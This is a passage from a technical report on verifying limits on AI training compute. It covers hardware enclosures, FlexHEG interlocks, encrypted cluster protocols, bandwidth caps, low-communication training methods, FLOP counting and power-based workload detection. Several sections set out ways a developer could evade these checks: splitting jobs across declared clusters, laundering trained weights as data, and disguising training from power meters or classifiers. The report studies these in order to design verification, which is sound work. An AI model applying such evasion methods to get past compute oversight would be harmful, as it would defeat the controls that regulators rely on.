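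The new CPU is part of the change. Blackwell racks of 72 GPUs use Nvidia's Grace CPU, and Nvidia's technical description of the Rubin platform lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. The Blackwell results above come from servers with Intel processors, so they do not carry over to Blackwell racks with Grace. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin chips are in full production, but the claims about a protected rack so far come only from Nvidia.

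Encrypting a rack's links is also easier than producing one trustworthy report about the rack. In June, Nertney and Gilson still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as a unified system. They promised to present a "multi-node solution", but this may mean several trays in one rack rather than several racks, since each tray is itself a computer.

### Where to draw the physical boundary

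Encryption protects data on the links, but a Prover can still try to open the hardware. Petrie and Aarne propose a secure enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. They consider enclosing a chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or a whole data centre.

An enclosure around a single chip leaves the least to attack. Altering the circuits inside would probably take specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam machine. But all data leaving the chip also leaves the enclosure, so it needs encryption, which has the drawbacks described above. A B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so any layer between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. Engineers would also have to fit the enclosure closely to each model of accelerator.

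A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack. It also leaves fewer links exposed. The company with 16,384 accelerators would have that many units if it enclosed each chip, but 228 if it enclosed racks of 72.

The main drawback is repair, because the Verifier would prefer that nobody opened an enclosure after sealing it. Llama 3's training record gives a rough idea of how often repairs might require this. Suppose that 300 of its 466 interruptions had each required someone to open the enclosure around a faulty accelerator, which is pessimistic because a restart clears many faults. An enclosure around a single chip would then need opening about once in eight years, one around an eight-GPU server once a year, one around a rack of 72 GPUs every 40 days, and one around a hall of 16,000 five or six times a day.

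Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside the unit so that it can survive a few failures. This is easier in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where a failed chip disrupts the routes that pass through it. But at the failure rate above, a rack sealed for four years would lose about half its accelerators. Spares would be enough only if most faults could be fixed without opening the rack.

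A breach also does more damage in a larger enclosure. Someone who got into a rack would reach 72 accelerators instead of one, and a larger surface has more places for a flaw. Staff have to enter and leave a hall every day, so the authority could not seal it and would have to rely on guards, cameras and seals on individual machines. These measures may be enough to verify past use, because tampering with thousands of machines unnoticed would be hard, but they would not stop a Prover from openly breaking the rule.

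The authority can use more than one boundary. If the chips encrypt everything that passes between them, as Nvidia describes for Vera Rubin, a technician who opens the rack still cannot read the traffic. If the rack is also sealed, an attacker would have to break two barriers, and an authorised repair would remove only the outer one. Of the options Petrie and Aarne consider, this combination looks the most practical for new hardware, though older racks would have only the outer barrier.

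### The work inside the unit

If the problems of binding and switch control were solved and each of the company's 228 racks could produce one reliable report, the Verifier would have a list of the accelerators in every rack, evidence that each ran approved firmware, and assurance that no unlisted machine had joined the exchange of data within the rack. This would settle completeness and connection within each rack, but it would not show which racks were working together, because the links that join them into one training job lie outside the unit each report covers.

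A rack's report, like a single chip's, would leave out how much work the machines did and what it was for. Confidential computing can make the work harder to measure. Asad and Grunseid note that Nvidia's protected mode disables detailed profiling of the GPU and some of its timers because they could leak information about the job. An inspector might have wanted to use those tools to estimate how many operations a chip had performed. A reliable count would have to come from a component inside the protected boundary that the Verifier trusts to release the total and the Prover trusts to release nothing else.

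## Controlling which machines can join and communicate

Besides releasing a total, a trusted component inside the protected boundary could control which machines joined the job, if an accelerator could exchange data only through that component. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie and Aarne describe in their report for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

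### The FlexHEG design

A FlexHEG combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure. The processor's design would be open source, so a government that distrusted the manufacturer could compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design. To enforce rules, the enclosure must disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. Otherwise, a Prover who no longer cared about getting caught could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

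How far the Verifier can trust the guarantee processor's measurements depends on where the processor sits. It could plug into a spare slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory from there, or it could measure power use, as an early prototype does. But a sophisticated Prover might feed it false readings in either case. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a guarantee processor placed so that all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through it. An interlock can block traffic as well as observe it. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so engineers could adapt it to new chips faster and chipmakers would have to disclose less about their designs.

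Each interlock handles only its own accelerator's traffic, which reveals little about the whole job. But every link has an interlock at each end, so the interlocks' combined records would show which accelerators sent data to which others, and therefore how far the job extended.

The easiest place to add an interlock is probably the network card. Modern cards handle up to 800 gigabits a second, often encrypt what they send and contain programmable processors, and companies other than the accelerator's maker can supply them. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between cloud customers. However, GPUs in the same rack may communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. The enclosure would then have to surround the whole group of GPUs that share NVLink, and the Verifier would get no information from the interlock about exchanges within the group. An interlock closer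 to the chip would miss less traffic but would have to handle much higher data rates. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory and up to 900 over NVLink, compared with 128 over PCIe.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Before a job starts, the guarantee processors set up encrypted connections among the accelerators that will take part. The protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares a graph of the job, which lists the accelerators by their unique IDs and shows which may send data to which others.
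2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which its own accelerator needs to send data.
3. It obtains those devices' public keys, either from an outside authority or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
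6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys that arrive, and it can also check that it has approval to communicate with their senders.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

Public-key encryption lets anyone write a message that only the holder of the matching secret key can read. It is slow, so the protocol uses it only to deliver the session keys. Encryption with those keys is fast enough for the job's data. An operator could plug an unlisted accelerator into the network, but it would receive only encrypted data that it could not read, and the other machines would reject anything it sent.

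The seven steps alone cannot limit the size of the cluster, because they do not compare the processors' copies of the graph. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends to one neighbour and receives from another. The Prover could therefore give each processor a small graph showing only its neighbours and build a ring of 16,384 accelerators without any processor detecting more than three. To prevent this, the processors could exchange a hash of the full graph before releasing their keys, or an authority could compare all the requests.

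### Who approves a connection

The two ways of looking up keys in step 3 lead to very different systems.

If an outside authority supplies the keys, each guarantee processor sends it a request for permission that lists the intended recipients. The authority can refuse, or it can limit the connections' bandwidth or duration. If it approves, it returns the keys with a signed approval. The authority therefore learns the cluster's configuration before any work begins. Petrie and Aarne add that a central service would reduce the amount of public-key cryptography, which could become a burden in a very large cluster where every device communicates with every other.

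If the keys come from a local table, the processors can form a cluster without contacting anyone. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, as Nvidia already does for customers who check attestations on air-gapped systems. Under an agreement between rival states, each state that monitored chip production could publish its own table, and third parties could check that the tables matched. But the table shows only which devices are genuine. The processors would also need a stored rule to determine whether a device may take part in a particular job or in a cluster of a given size.

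| | Outside authority | Local table |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority learns before a job | The declared connections | Nothing |
| Limits it can set for one job | Recipients, bandwidth and duration | None, beyond rules already stored in the processors |
| If the authority is unreachable | No new job can start | Jobs start as usual |
| How it excludes a compromised device | It refuses the next request | It has to distribute a new table |

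The choice therefore determines whether starting a job depends on a central service. A job already running could continue through an outage, since its processors have their keys. But large jobs can be interrupted often. Meta's training of Llama 3, for example, was interrupted nearly nine times a day. Whenever a spare accelerator replaced a failed one, the machines around it would need its key and permission to use it, so a long outage could stop a large job too. Approvals with a time limit would also need renewal.

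An authority could reduce this dependence by approving the spares in advance, in a signed document that the guarantee processors check themselves. The operator would then need a response from the authority perhaps once a month, instead of at every start and repair. A local table also depends on a central party, which must sign the updates that add newly made chips. Those updates are less urgent, however, and an outage at the central party would delay expansion without affecting machines already in the table.

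### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt its traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and reveals any alteration. They allow about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for detecting alterations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations per second, so the two tasks together would use a share of its power equal to 75 times the traffic in bytes per second, divided by 1.98 × 10^15.

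| Traffic | Bytes a second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 1.28 × 10^11 | About 0.5% |
| NVLink | 9 × 10^11 | About 3% |
| Accelerator memory | 3 × 10^12 | About 11% |

The printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the PCIe bandwidth given elsewhere in the paper produces the stated result.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates of how much computing power, energy or circuit-board space the encryption would take up. Slowdown is measured separately. In two of Asad and Grunseid's tests, protected training took 11 to 13 per cent longer. Purpose-built circuits could do better, since AES-GCM lets them prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent, and 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation. On those figures, encrypting NVLink would be acceptable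 under a regulation, but encrypting all memory traffic would be too expensive.

### Shared keys and switches

The protocol gives each sender one session key, shared with all its recipients, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. If all 16,384 accelerators in a cluster communicated with each other, using a separate key for each sender-recipient pair would require about 268 million keys, and each sender would have to encrypt the same data thousands of times.

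The drawback is that one compromised device exposes the traffic of every device that sends to it. Suppose accelerator A sends data to B and C. If the Prover extracts A's session key from B and can tap the network, it can read what A sends to C and send C forged data that appears to come from A. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally sign a summary of everything it has sent, using a private key that B does not hold. This would expose forgeries but not stop the eavesdropping. Engineers would also have to make sure that an ordinary lost packet was not mistaken for an attack.

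A few compromised devices could also defeat a limit on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which the Prover splits a training job between two clusters that it has declared separate. Each cluster calculates and averages its own gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model's weights. The compromised devices then carry these averages between the clusters. The Prover would have to break into only those few devices, so even expensive tampering could be worthwhile.

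Switches that perform calculations on passing data add to the risk. They have to decrypt the data first, so each would need its own guarantee processor and would hold the session key of every accelerator that sent it data. Under the shared-key scheme, that would make such a switch a more valuable target than most accelerators.

### Fixed sets and limits on bandwidth

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, proposed a simpler control, which they called the "fixed set". As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips in a pod are authorised in advance to exchange data quickly only with each other, and the pod's connection to the outside is slow. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip or altered firmware, and stop working if they detect one. No authority has to approve individual jobs. But chips fail, and it is still unclear whether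 an owner could replace one securely without opening a way to add others.

They also describe an alternative, the "adjustable cap", which lets an authority change the limit later. Each chip checks the identity of any chip it connects to and may communicate with only a set number of other chips. Like the FlexHEG protocol, this would need a way to handle rings, because even a low cap on each chip's partners does not by itself limit the size of the cluster.

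Scher and Thiergart regard limits on bandwidth between groups of chips as an especially promising way to distinguish training from inference. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and an external connection that can carry the text of users' conversations but is too slow for gradients. They think this would require physical access to the chips and only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not have to see the operator's code.

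Limiting the bandwidth between groups of machines is attractive because it would hinder conventional training far more than inference. In conventional training spread over several groups, each group has to share a gradient at every step, with one number for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable weights). For a model with 72 billion parameters, at four bytes a number, the gradient is 288 gigabytes. Sending it once over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take 6.4 hours, and training needs many thousands of steps. For inference, the same connection could carry three million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a second at four bytes each, enough for a very large chat service.

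The restriction on communication has to cover every route out of the group. If it applied only to NVLink, the operator could send data over PCIe to the CPU and from there to other chips, although O'Gara and colleagues expect this to slow the training.

### Training that needs little communication

The calculation above assumes that the groups exchange a full gradient at every step, but newer training methods communicate less often. The best known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of accelerators trains a complete copy of the model on its own data for H steps, then calculates the change in its weights. The groups average these changes, update the shared model and start again from the result. Because they communicate once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H. Later versions also compress the changes,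 or send them in pieces while training continues.

Google's latest version also lets the groups run at different speeds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models with eight groups, using a central program to merge updates from whichever groups had sent them. The models had up to 9 billion parameters and did about as well on text and image tests as conventionally trained ones, while training used roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method can combine different generations of chip, which would help a Prover who had to gather hardware from many places. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the paper's results for millions come from simulated hardware failures.

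*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest demonstration over the ordinary internet, in which volunteers paid through a blockchain helped train a 72-billion-parameter model. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. They trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the GPUs were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure was about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run of the same type with a 10-billion-parameter model. The newer method is called SparseLoCo, and *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) puts the 72-billion-parameter run at roughly seven times the scale of the largest decentralised run before it.

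SparseLoCo makes each update about 146 times smaller by sending only 64 of every 4,096 numbers and rounding each to two bits. It saves what it leaves out for later rounds. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, which trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 per cent against Llama's 65.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The comparison is loose because the training data differed, but splitting up the job clearly did not do severe harm to the model's performance.

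The connection speeds in the paper look wrong, however. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant could download at most 500 megabits a second. With their compression settings, an update is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download 19 of them in every round. At that speed, the downloads would take about ten minutes. Finishing in 70 seconds needs more than 4 gigabits a second, so Lidin and colleagues may have meant megabytes.

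Under a bandwidth limit of 100 megabits a second, each exchange would take about 50 minutes and the GPUs would be computing for less than 30 per cent of the time, so the run would take about three and a half times as long. The same limit would make conventional training of this model, split between the same participants, more than 500 times slower. A limit that would effectively prevent conventional joint training would therefore cause only an expensive delay here. The Prover could shorten that delay by exchanging updates less often, but this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

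Covenant-72B also shows a weakness in relying on a declared graph of connections. Its participants exchanged updates through ordinary cloud storage, without linking their machines directly, so a graph of links between accelerators would have shown 20 unrelated jobs. Interlocks would still have handled the outgoing updates, but as external traffic. A rule would therefore have to restrict or account for what accelerators send to storage as well as what they send to each other.

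### How far evasion could go

Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, roughly a two-hundredth of a 10^26 ceiling. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimated what a larger training run would take. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff helped propose an international ban on large training runs. The proposal would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman modelled a developer who kept every site below that threshold, connected the sites at 100 megabits a second and trained for up to two years.

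| Training compute (FLOPs) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute an efficient central run would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column falls behind because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer would have to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. At 10^26 FLOPs, the developer would break the rule, but a central run could match the resulting model with about a fifth of the compute. The developer would also need about 75,000 H100s, more than four times the 16,384 accelerators in the earlier example, which could reach the same total in 177 days.

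The estimates for 10^24 and 10^25 are much more credible than the one for 10^26. Rahman based his main efficiency formulas on experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters, and he extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number of groups. He acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26. Even so, two sites are enough to exceed the lowest threshold, and Covenant-72B, with more than two participants, has already come within about a factor of two of it.

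Rahman considers caps on bandwidth ineffective because a developer with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at each site can easily pay for a faster internet connection, and no authority could audit every broadband customer. This is a good objection to limits on internet connections, but it does not apply to a limit built into the chips, which would move with them. His own figures suggest that a tight limit would make the hardware for a large training run much more expensive. Reaching 10^25 FLOPs costs $31 million in hardware at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10.

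At 10 megabits a second, a pod could still exchange about 300,000 tokens of text a second with its users. But loading a one-terabyte model would take nine days, and services that handled video would be impractical. Rahman's figures apply to sites of about 16 H100s, so the effect on pods of 128 chips could be different. A built-in limit may still be worth having, but it would have to be tight enough to inconvenience lawful users, and it would not affect chips already sold without it.

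Monitoring traffic from outside looks harder still. Rahman calculates that each site could contribute to a run above 10^25 FLOPs with less than 40 megabits a second of encrypted traffic, less than an average American household connection can carry. The developer could vary the timing of this traffic to make it look like something else. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes and that a developer could lengthen the interval further. Data volumes and network addresses might still reveal that sites are working together, but only if cloud companies shared their records.

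The definition of a cluster may need to change too. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs are together slightly slower than 16 H100s, so a registration rule with a threshold set at the speed of 16 H100s would not cover them. But the A100s have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman recommends thresholds for memory as well as speed, combined with chip registries, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

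O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken workload attestation and limits on cluster size the most. They expect it to have less effect on licensing and location checks, which apply to each chip wherever it is. A ceiling on total training operations could also still work if the count included operations done at other sites and was sent with the data.

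## Counting computation across the cluster

As part of the FlexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count computation across a cluster. Each interlock records the operations used to produce the data its accelerator holds, and attaches that record to whatever the accelerator sends out. The main alternative is compute accounting, which checks declared jobs against the chip time a cluster could have delivered.

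### A count that travels with the data

Each interlock needs a running count of its own accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's performance counters, examining the programs it receives or estimating the count from its power use. The interlocks then combine their counts in four steps:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
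2. The interlock creates a new session ID for itself and sets the count for that ID to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its whole table of session IDs and counts in front of the data.
4. Whenever data arrives, the interlock adds any new IDs to its own table. For an ID already in the table, it keeps whichever count is higher.

A single running total would count some operations twice when data came back to a machine that had already worked on it. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. A adds that total to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. With tables, B sends back two entries, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own entry, so it adds only B's and gets 3,000.

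Keeping the higher count is safe because an accelerator's count can only rise, so the higher count is the more recent one. This rule is essential in training, where accelerators exchange results repeatedly. If two machines instead added each other's totals to their own, the totals would double at every exchange and grow about a thousandfold over ten exchanges.

When a model leaves the cluster, the interlock can sign a certificate containing the full table. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series, describes such certificates as receipts that an auditor can trace back to the model's random starting point and add up. This would expose the company that splits one training run into four declared jobs, because the counts from earlier jobs would stay with the weights.

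The count can be too high, because an interlock counts everything its accelerator has done since the last restart. An accelerator that answered users' requests for a month before joining a training run would add about 10^21 unrelated operations to the count. If all 16,384 accelerators in the earlier example had done this, they would use up about a sixth of a 10^26 ceiling before training began. The operator can avoid this by restarting the machines first, but any later exchange of data with another job would merge the two jobs' tables.

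An accelerator may still be calculating the end of a long message when its interlock sends the table at the front. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add an allowance for those extra operations in advance and halt the message if the accelerator exceeds it. These allowances would not build up, because each recipient keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

### The size of the table

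Each entry uses 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a table for a million accelerators is roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another.

That is true only of large messages. At 100 gigabytes a second, the 30-megabyte table takes 0.3 milliseconds to send. A one-gigabyte message takes 10 milliseconds, so the table would add 3 per cent. But a one-megabyte message takes only 0.01 milliseconds, and adding the table would make it take about 30 times as long. Even in a cluster of 16,384 accelerators, where the table is less than half a megabyte, it would add nearly half to the time for a one-megabyte message. Engineers could combine small messages into larger ones. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that intermediate machines could summarise the counts of whole groups, but the groups must not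 overlap, or the double counting would return.

A complete log of operations would be far larger than the table of counts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten programs a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. With 100,000 accelerators, the log would grow by a gigabyte every second, or about 32 million gigabytes a year. The table of counts for the same cluster would take 2.8 megabytes, however long the job lasted. The full log is impractical mainly because every interlock would need a copy of it. One accelerator's part would be only about 315 gigabytes a year, so each machine could keep its part for an auditor to inspect after an incident.

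### Computation hidden in outside data

The interlocks count only the computation done behind them, so they have no record of the computation used to produce data that comes in from outside. A Prover could train a model with 10^26 operations, disguise its weights as part of a new training set and start again with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and propose two defences.

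One defence is to audit where the data came from. The interlock records the size and hash of everything that enters, and an auditor later inspects the data, perhaps by sampling, and certifies that people produced it. Suppose the Prover hides a model with 72 billion parameters (144 gigabytes at two bytes a parameter) in 60 terabytes of text. A sample of 1,000 random passages would have about a 91 per cent chance of including some of the hidden weights. The auditor would still have to recognise them, and Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could encode a model in benign-looking data.

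The other defence is to delay the use of outside data. The auditor need only confirm having seen the data's hash long enough ago, or find the hash in an old enough entry of a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne describe a system that halts each run at 10^26 FLOPs and makes outside data wait three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine waits between them, which total 27 months. The whole sequence would take 30 months if each run lasted about nine days, which would require some 317,000 accelerators at 4 × 10^14 FLOPs a second. With 16,384 accelerators, each run would take 177 days and the sequence about seven years.

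Delaying a collection of old books by three months would do little harm, but users' requests cannot wait that long. Petrie and Aarne would therefore let in small amounts of unexplained data and log the total so that it could not build up unnoticed. The allowance would have to be much smaller than a model. A connection of 100 megabits a second, enough for a very large chat service, could bring in the 144 gigabytes in just over three hours.

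Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of only seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from working on one model at the same time. This looks too optimistic now that developers can train with so little communication. The participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates about every 21 minutes, so a ten-second delay would have slowed them by less than 1 per cent. To work against this kind of training, the delay would have to last hours, or the interlocks would have to treat the updates as unexplained data and refuse them once the allowance ran out.

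### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues describe a version of compute accounting for chips with suitable security features. Each job's certificate records how many chip-hours the job used. The Verifier adds these up and compares the total with the number of registered chips multiplied by the hours they were available. Compute accounting therefore doesn't require checking each message against a table. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of its chips' activities, which it could use to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

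A cluster of 100,000 chips can deliver 876 million chip-hours a year. If the certificates account for 832 million of them, about 5 per cent remains unaccounted for, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all year. At 4 × 10^14 FLOPs a second each, those chips would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, more than half of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling.

The share of a cluster's capacity that a Verifier can leave unexplained falls as the cluster grows. To detect anything above 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, as with the buffer described earlier, it could leave 4 per cent unexplained on 100,000 chips but only 0.4 per cent on a million. Honest operators also lose time to breakdowns and maintenance, so they would need a way to prove when their chips had been idle.

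Existing chips do not issue such certificates, so the Verifier would have to estimate how much chip time the declared jobs needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with external sensors.

| Approach | What the Verifier does | How a Prover could gain hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient use | Divides each job's operations by the highest speed the chips could have sustained | By running the job faster than the Verifier thought possible |
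| Measure operations | Estimates total operations from power and other readings, and limits how many may be repeats | By using less energy per operation than the Verifier assumed |
| Match physical patterns | Counts the hours in which power or traffic looked as the declared job should | By fitting the job into fewer hours while imitating its pattern |

Suppose a Prover declares a job of 10^25 FLOPs and the Verifier believes that its chips can sustain at most 40 per cent of their peak speed of 10^15 FLOPs a second. The Verifier would then expect the job to take 6.9 million chip-hours. If the Prover's engineers have secretly reached 50 per cent, the job takes only 5.6 million, which leaves a fifth of the declared time for hidden work. To limit hidden work to 5 per cent of that time, the Verifier would have to know the achievable speed to within about 2 percentage points. Baker and colleagues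 report that this speed can vary from below 1 per cent of peak to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If the Verifier overestimates it, an honest operator with slower software could not account for all its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help such an operator to improve its efficiency.

Repeated operations add to the uncertainty. Training software often recalculates intermediate results because fetching them from memory would be slower. A job that needs 10^25 FLOPs without repeats might therefore perform 1.5 × 10^25 with them. If the Verifier accepts the higher figure but the Prover avoids the repeats, the Prover can use the remaining 5 × 10^24 for something else. The authority could forbid repeats, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient.

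### How much a power meter can rule out

Power is attractive to measure because a meter can sit outside the chip, where the operator's software cannot alter its readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how tightly power readings limit hidden work. The study used the A100 and assumed that the declared job had run, and in the number format the Prover declared.

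This is difficult because the energy used per operation varies. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A Prover could run the declared job on numbers that take little energy to multiply and use the energy saved for hidden work in an 8-bit format, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power lets the Prover use a little more energy for hidden work.

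Let h be the declared job's share of the chip's peak capacity. Energy limits the hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, to h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26. The remaining chip time limits it to 2 × (1 − h), because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The smaller of these limits is largest when h is 0.42, where it equals 1.16. In the worst case, the meter therefore could not rule out that the hidden operations outnumber those the chip could perform in its declared format if it did nothing else.

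That figure assumes the Prover can gain every advantage at once, which may be impossible. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while the declared job used about 0.22. The total energy matched that of an honest run.

The Verifier can reduce the uncertainty by rerunning the declared job and measuring its energy use. This lowers the worst case to 0.34 only if the Verifier also knows the clock speed at which the Prover's chip ran. Otherwise the worst case stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready to determine the clock speed. They reached their lowest figure, 0.059, by also assuming that the hidden work resembled two language-model calculations they had measured and that the chip had stayed warm throughout.

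Even 0.059 is too much for the example above. It is a share of peak capacity, so for chips that average 40 per cent of their peak, it amounts to about 15 per cent of normal output, three times the 5 per cent margin. The figures come from one model of GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole facility. They also could not vary the clock speed, which might have given the Prover more room. The results are a strong reason not to rely on power alone to count operations, either in compute accounting or inside an interlock.

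### Telling training from other work

Power readings are better at showing what type of work a chip is doing. Workload classification sorts activity into broad categories, such as training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues consider it useful as a supplement but too coarse to complete any of their four parts of verification, because it cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Several experiments in 2026 measured how well it works.

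*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings were taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier correctly identified 98.2 per cent of runs as training or not training. It missed 1.1 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. At that rate, each daily check of 100,000 lawfully used chips would produce about 3,060 false alarms. A Verifier could reduce these by combining results from chips on the same job or by raising the threshold for an alarm, but a higher threshold would miss more training.

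They then disguised training using 20 families of methods, such as mixing it with inference, slowing the chip's clock or imitating cryptocurrency mining. To simulate a new disguise, they trained the classifier without one family at a time, then tested it on that family. Accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, including on attacks designed by studying earlier classifiers. However, a Prover would choose the best disguise available, and accuracy on the hardest workloads was only 43 to 87 per cent. The results for clusters are more encouraging. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of training spread over several GPUs, although no test used more than eight. The method depends on chips that prevent their operator from falsifying the readings.

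A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in a GPU's power cables ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their method separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The step in which training updates the weights was especially easy to recognise. They also recorded 680 attempts to disguise training as inference. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the method worked against many of these disguises but not all.

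*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses this type of measurement to check a declared workload, which brings the measurement closer to accounting. Its recordings come from an Nvidia H200 and include episodes of training hidden in a job declared as answering users' requests. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared and colleagues, 2026) instead uses timing and memory tests to find statistical signs that a GPU is busy. These tests do not need trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters, but they do not count operations.

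Putting a probe on every chip could require millions of devices, so Kimpson and colleagues studied a single meter for a whole facility. In conventional training, all the accelerators calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their software follows that rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

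Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight ways to hide training that defeated the software. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale training, hiding also meant that a model needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to learn equally well.

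These results come from simulated power readings. Other jobs with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The method also assumes that the accelerators run in sync. Groups of accelerators that train at different speeds, as in Google's latest version of DiLoCo, might produce a much weaker signal.

### Chips that are not on the list

Accounting fails if chips are missing from the register. Even if every listed chip-hour were fully explained, 5,000 unlisted chips could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOPs a year, which equals the 5 per cent margin.

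Custody checks track chips from the factory to their destruction. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify the location and owner of a random sample, with the help of cameras and IDs that are hard to forge, and that small owners be exempt. The samples could be small. If 5 per cent of the listed chips had left their declared sites, checking 59 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 5,000 of 5 million listed chips were missing, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. Inspectors would need a signed reply from each chip, because counting boxes would not expose dummy servers like those that smugglers allegedly showed to US inspectors.

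But random checks cannot select a chip that nobody registered. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Distributed training lets many sites work as one, and the chip supply chain is narrow. O'Gara and colleagues note that the supply chain depends heavily on Nvidia to design the chips and TSMC to make them. An inspector at the factory could compare the number of chips made with the number registered.

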